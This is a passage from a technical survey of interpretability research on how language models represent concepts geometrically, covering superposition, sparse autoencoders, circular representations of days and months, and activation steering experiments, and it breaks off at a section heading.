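# The geometry and topology of language model representations beyond single directions

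## Activations, directions and what a claimed shape has to show

A large language model computes with vectors, each a list of several thousand numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain what those vectors represent and how the model gets from them to its output. Most of this research has treated a vector as a sum of directions, one for each concept, but growing evidence points to richer arrangements. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists loops for the days of the week and the months, smooth curves for historical years, and curved surfaces for colours in image models. A plot can show such a shape even if the shape explains nothing about how the model works, so researchers spend much of their effort arguing about what each piece of evidence shows.

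### From text to the next token

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Each layer in a stack then adds its output to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one position an activation.

A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions into the current one, with weights that depend on how well the vectors at the two positions match. The feed-forward part (also called the MLP) handles one position at a time. It takes many weighted sums of the vector's entries, passes them through a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the vector. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traced these two roles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, as it named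 the larger of two numbers. One attention head copied the first number to the position of the second, the residual stream held the sum of the two representations, and feed-forward neurons compared the numbers.

At the end comes the choice of the next token. Write h for the final activation and u_y for the unembedding vector of token y, a fixed vector that belongs to that token. The probability of y after the text x is

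P(y|x) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ exp(h·u_y′),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The dot product h·u_y is the token's logit, and the formula as a whole is the softmax. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Only differences between logits count, since log(P(a|x)/P(b|x)) = h·(u_a − u_b). Adding a vector v to h therefore shifts the log odds between a and b by exactly v·(u_a − u_b). At this last step, any curve in activation space can act on the output only through dot products with fixed vectors. Earlier layers are nonlinear and face no such restriction.

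### Directions, superposition and storage

The linear representation hypothesis, in its basic form, holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h(x) ≈ z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_m(x)a_m.

Here z_j(x) measures how strongly feature j (such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog") is present in the text, and a_j is that feature's direction. Researchers disagree over what else "linear" should cover, which starts to matter once a feature needs more than one dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that activations have the form above. Linear accessibility, which does not follow from linear representation, means that each feature also has a probe vector b_j whose dot product with the activation equals z_j(x), up to a small error.

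The gap between them arises because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and language has far more than a few thousand features. In the proposed solution, superposition, the model stores more features than it has dimensions, along nearly perpendicular directions, and relies on few features being active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Take two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store their difference in a single number. A positive number means the first feature is on, a negative number means the second is, and this reading fails only when both are on. At p = 0.01 it recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features become. Three features fit into a plane in a similar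 way, at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active, a nonlinear readout recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which none is active.

Garg and colleagues bounded the width d needed to represent m features, at most k of them active at once, when a dot product must read off every feature to within an error ε. A width of order k² log m is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. If the decoder may be nonlinear, a classical result from compressed sensing reduces the required width to order k log(m/k). The upper bound for dot products comes from choosing the directions at random and making d large enough that every pair has a cosine below ε/k. The k active features then disturb any one reading by less than ε in total.

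By the formula in the proof, about 5,500 dimensions can hold a million directions with no cosine above 0.1, and doubling the dimensions squares the number of directions to a trillion. Reading features accurately takes many more dimensions. With ten active features and a permitted error of 0.1, the cosines must stay below 0.01, which requires a hundred times as many dimensions. That guarantees accuracy even in the worst case, when all the interference has the same sign. Real models presumably need only good accuracy on average.

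Researchers usually estimate the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each nonzero number by a learned dictionary vector and adding the results. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately with few nonzero numbers, and people then label each dictionary vector by reading the texts that activate it. The method always returns separate directions, whatever shape the activations have. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a relative of the SAE to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. They found ten features, each active over its own range of counts, that lie along one continuous curve.

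Superposition alone does not predict that curve. The essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that in the plain version of the theory, any set of nearly perpendicular vectors will do, and it does not matter which feature gets which vector. If the vector for Monday lies closer to Tuesday's than to Thursday's, the theory does not account for it, and we need to describe the arrangement as a shape.

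### The seven days under different descriptions

A researcher can represent each day of the week as one point, such as the average activation at that word across many sentences. The researcher can then describe the seven points in several ways, which imply quite different claims.

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. If the activations for "Monday" from different sentences form one cluster and those for "Tuesday" another, then the activations distinguish the days. The clusters alone don't show whether the days are arranged in order. At a coarser scale, all seven days may form a single cluster, well away from the months.

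The convex hull of points x₁, …, x_k is the set of all their weighted averages α₁x₁ + … + α_k x_k, where the weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. The hull of any finite set is a polytope. It is a simplex when the k points span k − 1 dimensions, so seven days that form a simplex take up six dimensions. Each point in a simplex has exactly one set of weights, so "half Monday, half Thursday" is a different point from every other mixture. This makes the simplex a natural description of uncertainty between categories. But every pair of days shares an edge, so having an edge does not distinguish Saturday and Sunday, which form the category "weekend", from Monday and Thursday, which form no category. If all the edges have the same length, the simplex also doesn't encode the order of the days.

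If the days instead sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, their hull is a flat heptagon, which is still a polytope but no longer a simplex. The distance between two days now reflects their order in the week: it is 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for days two steps apart and 1.95 for days three steps apart. Only neighbours share an edge. However, some mixtures are now ambiguous. The line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Saturday, and the crossing point is a mixture of either pair.

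A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional set that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. The circle through the seven days is a manifold of intrinsic dimension 1, because one number (the angle) locates a point on it, although it needs a plane to lie in. The character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found also has intrinsic dimension 1, but it twists through six dimensions. A manifold includes the points between the labelled ones, so calling the week a circle of meanings implies that the arc from Monday to Tuesday stands for something, perhaps late Monday evening. Seven points alone cannot support that claim, since one can draw a smooth closed curve through any seven points in any order. The route from Monday to Thursday along the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line between them passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where there is no day.

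A graph consists of nodes and edges, and the distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path. Joining each day of the week to the next gives a ring of seven edges, which defines order and distance but nothing between the days. A tree is a connected graph without loops, and it suits nested categories. For example, "day" branches into "working day" and "weekend", and these branch into the seven names. The two graphs give different distances, so measurement can distinguish them. Sunday is one step from both Saturday and Monday on the ring, but two steps from Saturday and four from Monday on the tree.

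### Four tests

Four questions separate a shape that someone can draw from a shape that matters to the model:

1. Baseline: does the shape fit the activations better than it fits shuffled labels, random vectors or an untrained model?
2. Occupancy: do activations from ordinary text lie on the shape, including the parts between labelled examples?
3. Steering: when an experimenter moves an activation along the shape, does the output change as the shape predicts?
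4. Use: does the model rely on the shape in its own computation, when nobody intervenes?

Some shapes appear in random data far more often than others. Seven labels placed at random around a circle fall in calendar order, clockwise or counterclockwise, once in 360 tries, but seven random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always form a simplex. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenged published simplices for animal categories on these grounds, obtaining similar shapes from categories of unrelated objects and from untrained unembedding vectors.

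The choice of baseline also matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Its experiments compared trained models with 100 randomised copies. In BERT, an older language model, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer much better than chance, but at no layer significantly better than they did from the randomised copies. In a second experiment, on the small model Pythia-160m, the starting word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the latitude and longitude of places. Layers with random weights lowered that to about 38 per cent, and only a comparison with those random layers isolated what the trained layers had contributed. Shuffling the labels would have tested only whether the activations carry any information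 about places.

A shape can clear a strict baseline even when most of it contains no activations. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the average activations for the seven days of the week are in perfect calendar order, but that no sentence produces an activation between them.

A well-filled shape may also have no effect on the output. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that a circle of months follows from word statistics, because how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. A shape that arises this way may have no further function. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a clearer case involving a linear readout, which could recover the moral framing of a text from a model's activations even though the framing had no measurable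 effect on the model's verdicts.

Steering is stronger evidence because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved activations along it, the output passed through the days in order. Together with the empty arcs that Gupta and colleagues found, this result also shows that a shape can do well at steering and badly at occupancy, so doing well on a stronger test does not guarantee doing well on a weaker one.

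The hardest step is from showing that a direction can steer the model to showing that the model uses it, as a toy case illustrates. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 according to some feature, but no later layer reads it. The second could drive the output but is 0 on every real input, and the model produces its normal answer by another route. An experimenter who suspects the diagonal direction (1, 1) takes an input at (−1, 0) and sets its position along the diagonal to that of an input at (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Because the second coordinate is no longer 0, the output changes, and the diagonal appears to be where the model stores the feature. Copying the whole activation would have exposed the mistake, because the second coordinate would have stayed at 0 and the output would not have changed. *Whose Effect Is It?* discusses this illusion, which Makelov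 and colleagues identified. More generally, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce, where they can switch on normally dormant circuits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention shows that changing the activation changes behaviour under the tested conditions, but does not identify the mechanism.

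To show that a model uses a shape, researchers have to examine its internal computation. They swap parts of an activation between two real inputs, delete a component, or work out which attention heads and neurons read the shape and what they do with it. The results differ from task to task. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads rotate one curve of character counts against another to detect the end of a line, whereas Qwen compares numbers along a single straight direction, even though its number representations are curved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that deleting a feature tests whether it is necessary only under the conditions tried, since another feature may compensate elsewhere. Large networks often contain several routes to the same answer, so if the output stays the same after a shape is deleted, the model may still have been using that shape before.

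## Features that need more than one dimension

In the basic form of the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction, and a single number measures how strongly the feature is present. This works for "is in French" but less well for the day of the week, because the days form a cycle, and they can't be arranged on a line so that every day is next to both the day before and the day after. They can be arranged this way on a circle, which takes two coordinates. However, any two unrelated features also take two numbers to describe, so a definition has to distinguish one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together.

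### When a feature breaks into parts

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed such a definition. A feature is a function f that gives a vector of numbers for every input in some set, and the feature is active on those inputs. "Day of the week", for example, might be active on every token that names a day. Ordinary text then produces a cloud of feature vectors. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the cloud, and split its coordinates into two groups a and b, so that one of two conditions holds:

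- The parts are independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a tells us nothing about b. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The cloud is a mixture of two parts that never occur together, and on one of them b is constant, so that part has fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed. A text about a poodle scores zero on every other axis.

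If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is

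M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum runs over all vectors v and constants c. It measures the largest share of the cloud that fits into one thin, flat slice, where "thin" is relative to the typical distance of the points from the slice's centre. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The days of the week are an example of how the mixture index works. Suppose all seven days are equally common and ε is 0.1. If each day has its own perpendicular axis, the slice where the Monday coordinate is near zero contains the other six days, and the index is 6/7, or 86 per cent. If the days sit at equal steps around a circle, no thin slice contains more than two of them, and the index is 2/7, or 29 per cent.

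This leads to a revised account of superposition, in which an activation is a sum of low-dimensional irreducible features, each in its own subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the width of the model, but the exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the features' dimension, so it is a quarter as large for two-dimensional features as for one-dimensional ones. A large gap remains between this lower bound and their upper bound. If the true maximum is close to the lower bound, a model can fit more features by storing each in as few dimensions as possible.

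### Searching for circles with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help find circles even though it returns separate directions. With only two dictionary vectors, it would need both to reconstruct almost every point on a circle, and its training penalises nonzero activations. A larger dictionary can lower this penalty by having many vectors spread around the circle, with only those near the current point active. Engels and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a ten-vector SAE on an artificial circle. Neighbouring vectors in this arrangement have a high cosine similarity, so grouping dictionary vectors by similarity should put the whole circle into one cluster.

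They therefore clustered the dictionary vectors, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

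The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active. Stronger activity gave a larger circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the search produced about 2,700 clusters from 65,536 dictionary vectors. It again found days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 clusters and found no other feature that was both interpretable and clearly irreducible. Such features may be rare, but the search may also have missed some, because it scored only two-dimensional projections and several clusters that ranked above those for days and months had no obvious interpretation.

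### Moving an activation around the circle

Engels and colleagues used calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether the circles affect the output. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 problems about days and 143 of the 144 about months, while Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can evidently have a circle of days without being able to do arithmetic on days.

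For the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation at the day token to a circle, with day k at the angle 2πk/7. To change the starting day from Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. This removes any other trace of the starting day, so the later layers can use only the position in the plane.

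They ran 294 such replacements for days and 1,584 for months at each layer. In the early layers of both models, the circle alone had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the target day. It usually had more effect than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest untouched, perhaps because the untouched part still encoded the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

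In layer 8 of Mistral, the circle fitted to the test prompts put the logit of the new answer 2.58 above that of the old one on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. The plane from the SAE cluster, which Engels and colleagues had found in other text, gave a difference of 2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1. The SAE plane transferred better between layers. When both were applied in layer 6, it still gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted in layer 8 left the two logits equal.

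A further experiment placed activations in layer 5 of Mistral at 100 different angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, so position in this plane is enough to determine the starting day, at least for these prompts. The experiment does not establish that the model finds the answer by rotating the circle. Replacing the rest of the activation with its average also creates states that no real prompt produces, which is a reason for some caution in generalizing the result.

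### Distance along a representation manifold

Irreducibility is a property of a cloud of points, and does not specify which point should stand for which value. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, supplied that link. They write an activation as

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x),

where ρ_f(x) is the strength of feature f in the text x and v_f(x) is a vector of length 1 in that feature's subspace. In the basic linear hypothesis, v_f is the same vector whenever the feature is present. Here it can turn. "Colour" is present in a text about a red car and in one about a blue car, but v_f points in different directions.

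A feature is a set of values together with a distance d between them. For the time of year, the values form a circle, and the distance between two dates is the shorter way around it. Modell and colleagues assume a continuous one-to-one map φ from these values to vectors of length 1. The vectors φ(z), for all values z, make up the representation manifold. This manifold has the same topology as the feature, so a cyclical feature gives a closed loop, a timeline gives a curve with two ends, and seven unconnected values give seven separate points. The loop can have any length and any number of bends.

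Their second assumption ties distance in the concept to cosine similarity. For values that are close together,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. Since g(0) = 1, the cosine for a small d is about 1 + g′(0)d², and the straight-line distance is therefore about √(−2g′(0))·d. If we divide any path into small steps and add them up, its length on the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times its length in the concept. Distances along the manifold thus match distances in the concept, up to a choice of unit.

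Cosine similarity between distant points on a curve need not match their distance along the curve. Let t be the time of year as an angle, and suppose a model represents it as (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√2. The cosine similarity is 0.43 for dates one month apart, −0.25 for two months and 0 for three. January is therefore closer to April than to March by cosine similarity, even though every month takes up the same length along the curve.

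Modell and colleagues suggest that a model bends a loop like this because the bends let later layers compute more with simple dot products. A gentle arc is enough to read off a value z, but reading off z² as well requires another dimension. They did not test this explanation.

For years in GPT-2, the order of the points along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve did not match calendar distances, because recent years were further apart. Replacing the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation between the distances along the curve and those on the new scale to 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97.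 The fit for colours was weaker.

The logarithmic result calls for caution because any curve will fit perfectly if we define distance in the concept as distance along that curve, and Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithm after the plain scale had failed. The formula is simple and the date has a rationale, so the fit isn't arbitrary, but models with other release dates would provide a better test.

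### Why word statistics produce circles

Karkada and colleagues derived both the loop of months and its bends from how often words occur together. Their proofs concern word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from co-occurrence. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is

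M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

An entry in the matrix is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. It is close to the pointwise mutual information of the two words, log(P_ij/(P_i P_j)). Training a word embedding is approximately equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this matrix. The word vectors come from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are vectors that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every word.

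Four seasons are enough to see a circle emerge. Suppose that M has these entries:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

By the formula for M, a season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near the neighbouring seasons 1.67 times as often, and near the opposite season exactly as often as chance. The eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) with eigenvalue 2, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) with eigenvalue 1 each, and (1, −1, 1, −1) with eigenvalue 0. After scaling, the words get these coordinates:

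- winter: (0.71, 0.71, 0)
- spring: (0.71, 0, 0.71)
- summer: (0.71, −0.71, 0)
- autumn: (0.71, 0, −0.71)

The dot products of the seasons' vectors reproduce the table. The first coordinate is the same for all four seasons, so subtracting the average removes it. The other two coordinates place the seasons a quarter-turn apart on a circle. They do so because two of the table's eigenvalues are equal, which follows from the table staying the same when every season moves forward by one. If every pair of different seasons had the entry 0.5, three eigenvalues would be equal instead, and the seasons would form a tetrahedron with no order. Tree-shaped co-occurrence produces another arrangement.

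With twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves that complete one, two or more cycles per year, and most come in sine and cosine pairs. The slowest pair has the largest eigenvalues and forms the circle. The faster pairs add ripples that don't show in a plot of the first two components. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between months. Their formula then gives the second wave at least half the amplitude of the first, so the months never form just a flat circle. Modell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Mistral, where the circles of days and months weave up and down when a third component is included.

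Using English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, Karkada and colleagues set all the month-to-month entries of M to zero, as if no two months occurred together more often than chance. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the time of year affecting many other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August than with December. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

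How much of this applies to large language models has to be tested. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had the predicted shape for both months and years. Years form an open curve because, unlike months, they do not repeat in a cycle. The derivation assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative for Wikipedia text. The theory still predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes.

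The word-embedding argument leaves out superposition, where overlap between directions is normally treated as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that overlap can help when features are correlated. They recorded which of 10,000 words appear in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained a small network to compress and rebuild this list. In a version with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to December. When "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is present too, which is often correct. When all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel. This is one explanation for why the vectors for related words lie close together, which plain superposition doesn't explain.

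In this setting, the circle forms only when the network has few dimensions. With twelve artificial features in a cyclic pattern, the network made a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Word embeddings keep the circle however many dimensions they have, because they learn to reproduce the co-occurrences themselves. Language models do neither of these tasks exactly, so it is hard to say which account describes them better.

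Circles can also arise when the data contain no correlations. Networks trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, arrange numbers in circles because they compute with sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues trained such a network on data in which no two numbers were correlated. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent when they kept only the sine and cosine directions of its embeddings, and to 3 per cent when they removed only those directions.

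A linear readout of a value-coding feature recovers a number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is true, such as whether the word is "December". A circle of months in a plot could therefore be one value-coding feature for an angle, or twelve presence-coding features that overlap because the months are correlated.

### Does a circle contradict the linear hypothesis?

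Part of the disagreement is about what the hypothesis claims. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) divides it into two claims, that features are directions and that features are one-dimensional. The paper describes Engels and colleagues as challenging only the second claim, and reports a reply by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that the first matters more. Engels and colleagues accept this. They regard their circles as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as non-linear only in that one dimension is not enough.

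If the circle of months is presence-coded, it is consistent with the second claim, because each month has its own direction and the twelve directions happen to lie in a plane. A value-coded circle does contradict the claim, but activations can still be sums of separate contributions. The recurrent networks in the 2024 paper are a more serious counterexample. They stored each item of a sequence at a different order of magnitude within the same subspace, like the layers of an onion, so every direction in that subspace mixes several items.

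Versions of the linear representation hypothesis also differ in how many features they cover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines the strong form as the claim that all features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form as the claim that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but finds ample evidence that directions approximate some features well. The weak form is therefore true but not very informative. As the survey points out, evidence that one feature is linear does not justify concluding that another is.

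In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use "weak" more specifically, to mean that an activation is a sum of points on nearly perpendicular manifolds, some of them straight rays from the origin and others curved. They also propose separating the two kinds by projecting an activation onto its own tangent space. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold. On a ray, the vector from the origin to a point lies along the ray, so it is in the tangent space. On a circle around the origin, that vector is perpendicular to the tangent. The projection should therefore keep the straight part and remove the circular part.

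This worked in a small network that Mackey and colleagues trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a short list of inputs. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the list but reduced addition to chance accuracy, while keeping only the remainder preserved addition but badly damaged the list. They then tested three language models, using a linear tool that decodes likely tokens from intermediate activations. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone outperformed the full activation on five of six sets of tests and matched it on the sixth. In OLMo-2 7B, arithmetic improved when they kept only the remainder. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, keeping only one part, whichever it was, made arithmetic worse. Most of what this tool can decode thus seems to lie in the tangent part, with arithmetic as the main exception.

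However, the method can miss circular features, so a large tangent part is weak evidence against them. The circles in GPT-2 grow with the strength of the feature and so form a cone. If the tip of the cone is at the origin, every point on the cone lies in its own tangent plane, and the projection keeps it as though the feature were straight. Mackey and colleagues describe their projection as a heuristic that may not catch every curved feature.

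Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. To state one of them, a researcher has to specify which changes of coordinates leave the representation essentially the same. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a group action. Any invertible linear change turns lines into lines and planes into planes, so if all such changes are allowed, "the days occupy a plane" is as linear a claim as "French occupies a line".

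The claim that the days sit at equal steps around a circle is stronger than the claim that they sit in order around a loop. If we stretch the plane of the four seasons to twice its width along the line from winter to summer, the seasons keep their order but now lie on an ellipse. A claim about a circle therefore holds only if we limit ourselves to rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. Claims about cosine similarity need the same limits, and they also rule out shifts unless we first subtract the average.

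Whether a feature counts as irreducible depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed. The definition by Engels and colleagues permits rotations and shifts but no stretching. Suppose a model stores two independent quantities along directions 60 degrees apart. Unless the quantities are normally distributed, no rotation makes the coordinates independent, so the pair counts as one irreducible feature, even though a suitable stretch would separate them. The circles of days and months stay irreducible even if stretching is allowed, because no linear change of coordinates turns a circle into two independent parts. For less familiar clusters with high scores, it would be worth checking whether a stretch separates them before calling them multi-dimensional features.

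## Days of the week: a continuous ring or seven separate states

The average activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a loop, and moving an activation from one day's position to another's changes the model's answer. These findings don't establish what, if anything, the arcs between the days represent. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on such a loop stands for a meaningful value of the concept. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* presents the loop as a guide to controlling models but describes the activations themselves as seven clusters in a circle.

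### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon, with gaps between them. To see whether other phrases would fill the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven day names. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and the late phrases closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. This suggests that the angle encodes time continuously, but the only evidence from this experiment is a plot. The experiment did not include phrases unrelated to time or test whether the shift affects the output.

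Wurgaft and colleagues made a stronger case. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them by correct answer, and fitted a periodic cubic spline to the seven averages. This spline is a closed loop that passes exactly through every average, with one cubic curve for each gap and no jump in slope or curvature where the curves meet. The seven averages alone determine the loop's path between them.

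They built a second curve from the outputs. Each question gives eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged these by correct answer, took square roots and fitted another spline. They measured the distance between two distributions p and q as

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is called the Hellinger distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Going from certainty about Monday to an even split between Monday and Tuesday covers a distance of 0.54. The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the neighbours of the correct day.

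Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, while straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the output curve. However, only seven of the 91 points behind these figures come from observations. Wurgaft and colleagues took the other 84 from the fitted splines, four for each pair of days. Their results for people's ages are more convincing because they used 91 averages, one for each age from 10 to 100, with no added points. Those correlations were 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

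For every pair of days, they then moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps. The probability passed through the days in order along the spline, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along a straight line. The outputs also stayed closer to the output curve along the spline, scoring 0.34 on a measure of deviation, against 0.93 for straight lines. The researchers then searched for activations that would make the output follow the output curve. The path they found fitted the activation spline better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42.

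The comparison with straight lines was not entirely fair. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while spline steering changed only the 64 components, which may account for part of the spline's advantage. The spline from Monday to Thursday also passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the straight line misses. A chain of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same averages as the spline, so it would be a better baseline for judging whether the curve matters.

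The output can also change gradually along a path whose intermediate points have no meaning. Close to the output, the logits depend almost linearly on the activation. Suppose the log odds of Tuesday against Monday rise steadily from −4 to 4 along a path. The probability of Tuesday is 2 per cent at the start, 12 per cent a quarter of the way along, 50 per cent in the middle and 98 per cent at the end. This would happen even if no text produced an activation between the ends of the path.

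### Steering in an early layer

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered in layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the result. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." because arithmetic questions push the model towards naming a day. The seven day names had 74 per cent of the next-token probability after the arithmetic questions, but only 2 per cent after these sentences. For a sentence about day s, they replaced the activation a at the day's name with

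a + σ(u) − c_s,

where c_s is the average for day s and σ(u) is the point at position u on a spline fitted as before. Everything else that the sentence contributed to the activation stays in place.

They moved u around the ring in equal increments and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and quickly between days. Steering in layer 28 gave a smoother change. When they steered in layer 2 and measured the effect in later layers, the steps became more pronounced with depth.

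The staircase also appeared with the arithmetic questions, which made it clear that the two groups had steered different things. The token for the day's name carries the starting day. Steering that token gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. The last token carries the answer, and steering it had no effect before layer 18 but succeeded 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. Moving the starting day in layer 2 changed the output in steps, while moving the answer in layer 28 changed it smoothly.

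Steps alone do not rule out a continuous ring, because a model could represent time continuously in layer 2 and sort it into seven days later, particularly since a sentence about a missed train needs no finer distinction. Gupta and colleagues needed other evidence that activations rarely lie on the arcs.

### Activation plateaus

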